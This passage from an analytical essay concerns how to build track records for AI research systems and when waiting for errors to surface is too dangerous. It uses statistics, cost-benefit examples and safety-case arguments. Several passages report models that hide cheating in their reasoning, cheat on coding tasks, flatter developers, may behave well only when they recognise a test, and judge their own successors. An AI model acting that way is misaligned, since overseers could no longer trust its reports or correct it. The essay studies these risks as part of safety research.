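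The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts the same day and made more corrections later in October. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This isn't an error rate, because a revision may fix anything from a misprint to a gap in a proof, and one day is a very short follow-up. A computer can check the formal versions that some manuscripts have, but readers have to check the rest. Checking all 722 at a day and a half each would take one expert almost five years, but a random sample of 100 would take about 150 days and give a usable error rate.

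Other public lists, such as the one in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, cover results from many AI systems. They show which results have held up so far, but they leave out most failed attempts, so they don't show how reliable any one system is.

### What a record leaves out

Companies choose which successes to publicise. OpenAI describes its case studies of GPT-5 in science as "curated illustrations" that are "not a systematic sample". The Google DeepMind agent that worked on 700 Erdős problems ended up with reported answers to 13. Someone who heard only about the 13 could easily think the agent solves most of the problems it tries. Publishing every attempt, as OpenAI did with First Proof's ten questions, gives a fairer record.

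Researchers also give better systems harder work, which can make an improving system look worse. In this example, the new version makes fewer errors on both kinds of task:

| | Error rate on easy tasks | Error rate on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| New version | 4% | 25% | 60% | 16.6% |

On the old mix of tasks, the new version's overall error rate would have been 8.2%. An agent's error rate can also fall because researchers learn which tasks it handles well and stop giving it the others. OpenAI warns that its own success rates may have risen partly for this reason. A record should therefore include the type and difficulty of each task, and someone other than the agent should rate the difficulty before the work begins.

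The hardest step is extending a track record from work that people can check to work they can't. OpenAI's success rates differ threefold between two kinds of technical work there, so a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement in interviews. An agent could have an excellent record of fixing broken code and still draw poor conclusions from an experiment, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did.

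A developer can test how well a system's record on easily checked tasks predicts its performance on research that is hard to check by using research questions with known answers. It might rank five versions of a system by their error rates on short coding tasks, then rank them again by their error rates on questions that experts have already spent months answering. If the two rankings are roughly the same, the coding record is useful evidence about research of that kind. If they are completely different, the developer needs a separate record for research. Neither result would establish how well the system performs on questions that no expert has answered.

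### When a new version replaces the old one

Models change faster than errors surface. In the studies that Iacono examined, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and 395 days old for journal articles. In 35 of the 40 studies, a successor to at least one of the tested models was already available, but only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked these studies for variety, not at random, so they may not be typical.

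OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A six-month follow-up of GPT-5.6's first outputs would come in January 2027, after both successors were released. If errors in papers surfaced as quickly as the security flaws described earlier, only about 17% of the errors that will ever be found would surface within 281 days.

A new version probably has much in common with the old one, so starting again from nothing would waste evidence. Counting the old record in full would be a mistake too, because training can remove old faults and add new ones. Statisticians can give the old checks a weight w between 0 and 1. If experts found x₀ wrong outputs in n₀ checks of the old version and x₁ in n₁ checks of the new one, the estimated error rate of the new version is

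(w·x₀ + x₁) / (w·n₀ + n₁)

Suppose the old version had 30 wrong outputs in 300 checks, and the new version has 2 in 50. With w = 0, the estimate is 4%. With w = 1, it is 9.1%. With w = 0.1, the old record counts as 3 wrong outputs in 30 checks, and the estimate is 6.3%.

The weight matters even more when the record contains no errors. After 300 clean checks, the old version's error rate is below 1%. With w = 0.1, its successor starts with the equivalent of 30 clean checks, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 10%. It would need another 270 clean checks to get back to 1%. If each check takes a day and a half, five experts would need almost four months, and the company might have released another version by then.

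Some parts of the record carry over to new versions better than others. Iacono suggests that a model's types of error may persist even when its scores change, and recommends retesting representative failures. If one version put the same patients in its training and test data, the developer can write a test for that mistake and run it on every later version. Even if the error took three years to surface, people can use the test to help check a new model within an hour. The developer can also keep its logging and review procedures, but should confirm that they catch the new version's errors.

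### Re-running a fixed set of tasks

To choose w sensibly, a developer needs to know how similar the two versions are, which it can find out by giving both the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tested 12 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks. The researchers measured the length of the tasks by timing skilled people on them, and summarised each model's ability as the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate. They also created shorter tasks to measure models from before 2023.

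The same approach works for research errors. Suppose experts know the right answers to 200 research tasks, and both versions attempt all of them.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 176 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 |

The old version of the system made 20 errors. The new version fixed 12 of those and introduced 4, for a total of 12. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 8% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The new version still makes eight of the old errors, which is a reason to keep testing for the old version's known faults. Because it also makes four new ones, there is reason to give its clean results little weight.

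A fixed set of tasks also becomes more accurate with age. If someone discovers three years later that one of the official answers is wrong, the developer can correct it and rescore every model version whose outputs it has kept, including versions that didn't exist when the experts wrote the answer.

Chan and colleagues list two weaknesses of evaluations like this. Tasks from public sources can leak into training data, so that a model remembers the answers. Models can also become too good for the tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluation group METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer can keep some tasks secret and replace a few at a time, running old and new tasks side by side for at least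 one version to link the scores.

### How researchers and forecasters earn trust

Human researchers rarely have a track record in this statistical sense. A scientist who writes four papers a year for 30 years produces 120. At 3% coverage, others would test about four of them, far too few to estimate an error rate. Colleagues trust her because they have watched her work, she can explain her choices, and inventing data would damage her career. She also remains roughly the same researcher from one year to the next, so her early work is evidence about her later work.

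A statistical record is more necessary for an AI system than for a scientist, because the system has no career to lose and its explanation of a choice may not be the real reason for it. Such a record is also more practical for an AI system, which can produce enough work in a month for an audit of 300 outputs.

Forecasters are a better model for such a record. In a forecasting tournament, organisers write each question with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Participants submit dated probabilities, and the organisers score every question that resolves, whether or not anyone doubted the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

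(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% for ten events, eight of which happen, scores 0.16. If she had claimed to be certain of all ten, she would have scored 0.20. She can expect her best score by stating the probability she actually believes.

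An AI research system could similarly attach to each claim a probability that it would survive a thorough check. The developer would log these probabilities before experts check a random sample of the claims. If the system gave 95% to each of 100 sampled claims and only 80 held up, its Brier score would be about 0.18, compared with 0.16 if it had given each claim 80% (lower is better). Readers would learn that the system was overconfident and could treat its "95%" as 80% for similar work. Experts could also check more of the claims with the lowest probabilities, provided they kept those checks separate from the random sample.

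The sampling has to be random because most research claims, unlike tournament questions, never resolve on their own. If the developer scored only the claims that outsiders tested, the system could state high probabilities for obscure claims with little risk to its score. Similarly, a forecaster with excellent scores on questions that resolve within a year may have no scores on questions about the next 30 years.

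## When waiting for errors is too dangerous

A track record grows as errors come to light, and by then people may have relied on the faulty work for years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Let e be the chance that a result is wrong, h the harm per month while people rely on it, T the number of months until they discover the error and stop, and L any further harm that nobody can undo. If C is the cost of checking first, including whatever people lose while they wait for the check, then relying on late discovery makes sense only if

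e × (hT + L) < C

This assumes that the check would always find the error. A check with sensitivity s prevents only that fraction of the harm, so the left side becomes s × e × (hT + L). A poor check is less worth running, but that doesn't make the result any safer to use. If the potential harm is large and no good check exists, it may be best not to use the result.

### An algorithm, a drug and an AI system

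Suppose an AI agent writes a new algorithm for a company's data processing and claims it is faster than the old one. There is a 20% chance that it is slower, which would waste $1,000 of computing a month. Engineers can see the running times, so they would notice within two months and switch back. The expected harm is 0.2 × $1,000 × 2, or $400. A thorough check would cost $2,000, so the company should just try the algorithm.

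Now suppose an AI-written analysis finds that a higher dose of a drug saves lives. There is a 10% chance that this is wrong and that the higher dose causes three extra deaths a month. Doctors would take 30 months to notice, because seriously ill patients die for many reasons. The expected harm is 0.1 × 3 × 30, or 9 deaths. A trial would take a year and cost $10 million. If the finding is right, the higher dose would prevent one death every two months, so the expected harm from waiting a year is 0.9 × 0.5 × 12, or 5.4 deaths. Running the trial first would therefore save an expected 3.6 lives, at about $2.8 million each. But if hospitals monitored deaths closely enough to notice the problem within a year, the expected harm from using the higher dose at once would fall to 3.6 deaths, and that would be better than waiting for the trial.

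Finally, suppose a company concludes that its new AI system is safe to deploy. There is a 1% chance that this judgement is wrong, and if it is, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 billion, or 100,000 lives. Almost all of this loss is in L, so finding the error sooner after deployment would help only if people found it before the catastrophe. If six more months of checking before deployment cost $10 billion and had a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, it would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200,000 each.

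All these numbers are invented, and the ones for the AI system are the most disputed. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe after a wrong judgement at one in a million would expect the six months of checking to save five lives, at a cost of $2 billion per life.

### When the safety argument may be flawed

The company may reply that it has calculated the risk and found it to be tiny. But such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

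P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even this higher rate is a lower bound on serious flaws, since journals don't retract every flawed paper.

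*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. One speaker put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The article estimates the chance that the safety assessment is flawed at something like one in 10 or one in 100, and argues that that chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. The actual risk could be far lower, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

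### Low stakes and high stakes

The data-processing algorithm is an example of what Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a low-stakes situation, in which a small number of decisions can't matter much. The system's average behaviour is what matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If it starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do lasting damage.

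Christiano uses ρ for the most loss one decision can cause, and k for the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from the feedback on a given one. The system can therefore cause a loss of up to ρk before retraining catches up. Over n decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, roughly proportional to ρk√n or less. With a hundred times as many decisions, this limit would be only ten times as high.

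Late verdicts make k larger. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each of which can cost at most $10. If verdicts arrive after a day, ρk is $10,000. If they take three years, it is about $11 million, which could bankrupt a small company. Christiano acknowledges that people may not learn for years which decision was best, so he sets the weaker goal of doing as well in expectation as a well-aligned system. He also warns that many small harms can add up. A society could deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes that people don't understand.

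AI research inside a company could be low-stakes with the right precautions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, it works for a fixed period such as 12 hours and sends back something like a paper, and then they reset the data centre. Two AI systems debate whether each answer or action is right, and the developers keep retraining the agent on the outcomes rather than waiting for errors to surface. Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't yet support a strong safety argument of this kind.

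These precautions limit what the agent can do inside the data centre, but the company may still act on the agent's paper. Bad advice about storing data wastes some computing time, whereas a paper that wrongly concludes that the next model is safe could lead to a single decision with enormous consequences.

### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin uses drug testing to explain a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients, while giving it to patients is much more informative but may kill them. Research that makes AI more capable can move gradually from safe to direct feedback. A system that learns to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move on to a real one, and finally try to raise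 a company's value by any legal means. Each step is riskier, but even at the last one a careless company could fail several times and learn from it.

Alignment research may have no such gradual path. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that pursues the wrong goals, and correct it after the catastrophe. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which favours the errors they miss. Griffin claims only that developers can safely collect feedback on capability research, not that making AI more capable is safe. If researchers can learn from failures in capability research but not in alignment research, alignment may fall behind even if the problem is solvable in principle.

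Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with the history of physics. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong about the aether for decades was tolerable because hardly anyone's safety depended on it.

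A mistaken safety assessment may cause harm before anyone discovers the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is scheming. If the judgement is too optimistic, the company deploys a misaligned system, and the first clear sign of the mistake may be the failure the assessment was meant to prevent. Until then, the misaligned system would help assess its own successor. If each assessment independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong assessment in ten generations is about 18%.

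Some wrong assessments would be discovered with less harm, because a misaligned system might first misbehave in minor ways. Bowkis and colleagues say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or they do something obviously deceptive. They doubt that methods tested on such models will work on systems more capable than people, and they expect errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than human errors.

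### What researchers can learn from weaker models

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research doesn't require anyone to deploy a dangerous system. He groups research by how people evaluate it. Some projects try to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. "Normal science", such as biology or physics, relies on experiments and mathematics, and its experts often agree. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, people can do little more than think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

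Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but didn't stop it. Other researchers can repeat this experiment and test rival explanations. They can work faster than biologists because their experiments run at computer speed and they can examine a model's internal workings directly.

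AI agents could do much of this empirical work, and some of it would improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and see how well it does on harder ones that people can still check. The results would help them judge how far to trust the model on problems that nobody can check.

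The immediate goal is an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, which Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). It would be much less powerful than a superintelligence, so it should be easier to make safe, and it could help with making a superintelligence safe. He still expects the final safety case to require some conceptual judgement, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

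The main objection is that good behaviour in weak models may not carry over to a system that could seize power. Carlsmith replies that people often predict untested behaviour correctly. For example, he can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him even if he has never handed Bob a knife. But Bob probably isn't pretending to be harmless, whereas a capable AI might behave well because it recognises a test. Carlsmith agrees that this is a crucial problem. Others object that more capable systems will have faults that weaker ones don't. Carlsmith answers that researchers could study the more capable systems too, as long as these can't take over immediately.

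Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether results carry over even to somewhat larger models. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* tested how well humans and Claude agents could train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. But the models they trained were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results disappeared in production.

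In a later study with the same main title, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception. Their best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it also made the model safer in a separate audit of its behaviour. In both studies, people could measure whether a method had worked, so neither is strong evidence about systems whose behaviour people can't evaluate.

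Carlsmith also points out that capability research has evaluation problems too. Models cheat on coding tasks and tell developers what they want to hear, which slows development and gives companies a commercial reason to fix these problems. But he cautions that a company can try again after a failed training run, which may be impossible after a flawed safety assessment, and that the fixes may come only once AI systems are much more powerful.

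Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people won't trust AI-written research enough to become overconfident. One commenter on their summary on the forum LessWrong expects readers to discount it so heavily that millions of AI papers change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. The main harm would then be lost productivity. Another commenter's example suggests that discounting may not be enough. Before 2008, financial analysts estimated the risk of mortgage investments using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their models fitted the data but failed together when prices fell. Readers would find it much harder to discount AI research for faults nobody has thought of than for faults they already suspect.

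Better alignment also doesn't guarantee lower expected harm. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If the chance of a serious error halves while the harm it could do rises tenfold, the expected harm is five times as large.

### Giving errors time to appear

A staged release lets a company rely on a result partially, by giving a new system to a few users first. Suppose a faulty system causes a serious accident once in 10,000 uses. In a first stage of 30,000 uses, the company should expect three accidents and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A full release with 10 million uses a month would cause about 1,000 in the first month. The company loses some sales during the first stage, and it learns only about faults that appear on a small scale, so a system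 that behaves well until it controls something important would pass.

A company can also wait before relying on a result, and wait longer when more is at stake. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error in it would have a 5% chance of surfacing in the next month. Waiting that month prevents 0.05% of the potential harm on average, which is worth $5,000 if the potential harm is $10 million and $500 million if it is $1 trillion. But the chance of an error surfacing falls to almost zero if nobody tests the result, so a company that waits should also pay for tests. Waiting can also slow the work. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that agents may sit idle until a review is finished.

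Reversible decisions limit the damage from errors that surface later. A developer can run a new AI monitor alongside the old one for six months, paying for both, and go back to the old one if the new one proves faulty. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that other people have downloaded. Even a reversible decision can become hard to undo if hospitals or power companies come to depend on the system.

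When a safety assessment depends on a result, the best protection is to replicate it independently before anyone relies on it. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument lowers the chance that every argument is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If their flaws have a correlation of just 0.1, that chance rises to about one in 10,000. Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model or a few closely related ones loses this protection. A replication by another copy of the same agent is therefore much weaker evidence than one by people or by a very different model.

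Replicators may also need a different attitude from ordinary scientists. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper on the safety of another particle collider, observes that scientists routinely ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right. That saves time in everyday research, but even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the error could destroy the world. The paper recommends having one team argue that the experiment is safe and another look for flaws in that argument. An AI company that did this would need to pay a second team of experts and give it access to confidential work.

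### When competitors don't wait

These measures put a company at a greater disadvantage when competitors move fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. A company that waited six months before each release could therefore fall more than one generation behind. Its caution would also protect people only from its own mistakes. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9%. That total falls only to 4.4% if one developer halves its risk, but to 2.5% if all five do.

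A rule that applied to every developer, such as a minimum period of outside testing for the most capable models, would remove much of the competitive penalty, but it would be hard to enforce across countries that don't trust each other. Carlsmith worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve, which is partly why he wants AI to do alignment research, since it could keep pace with AI-driven capability research. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush that work while AI capabilities were advancing very fast, and that extra time would be valuable. AI agents may be able to repeat a computer experiment in a day instead of a month, but they can't make a fault appear sooner if it takes two years of real use to show.
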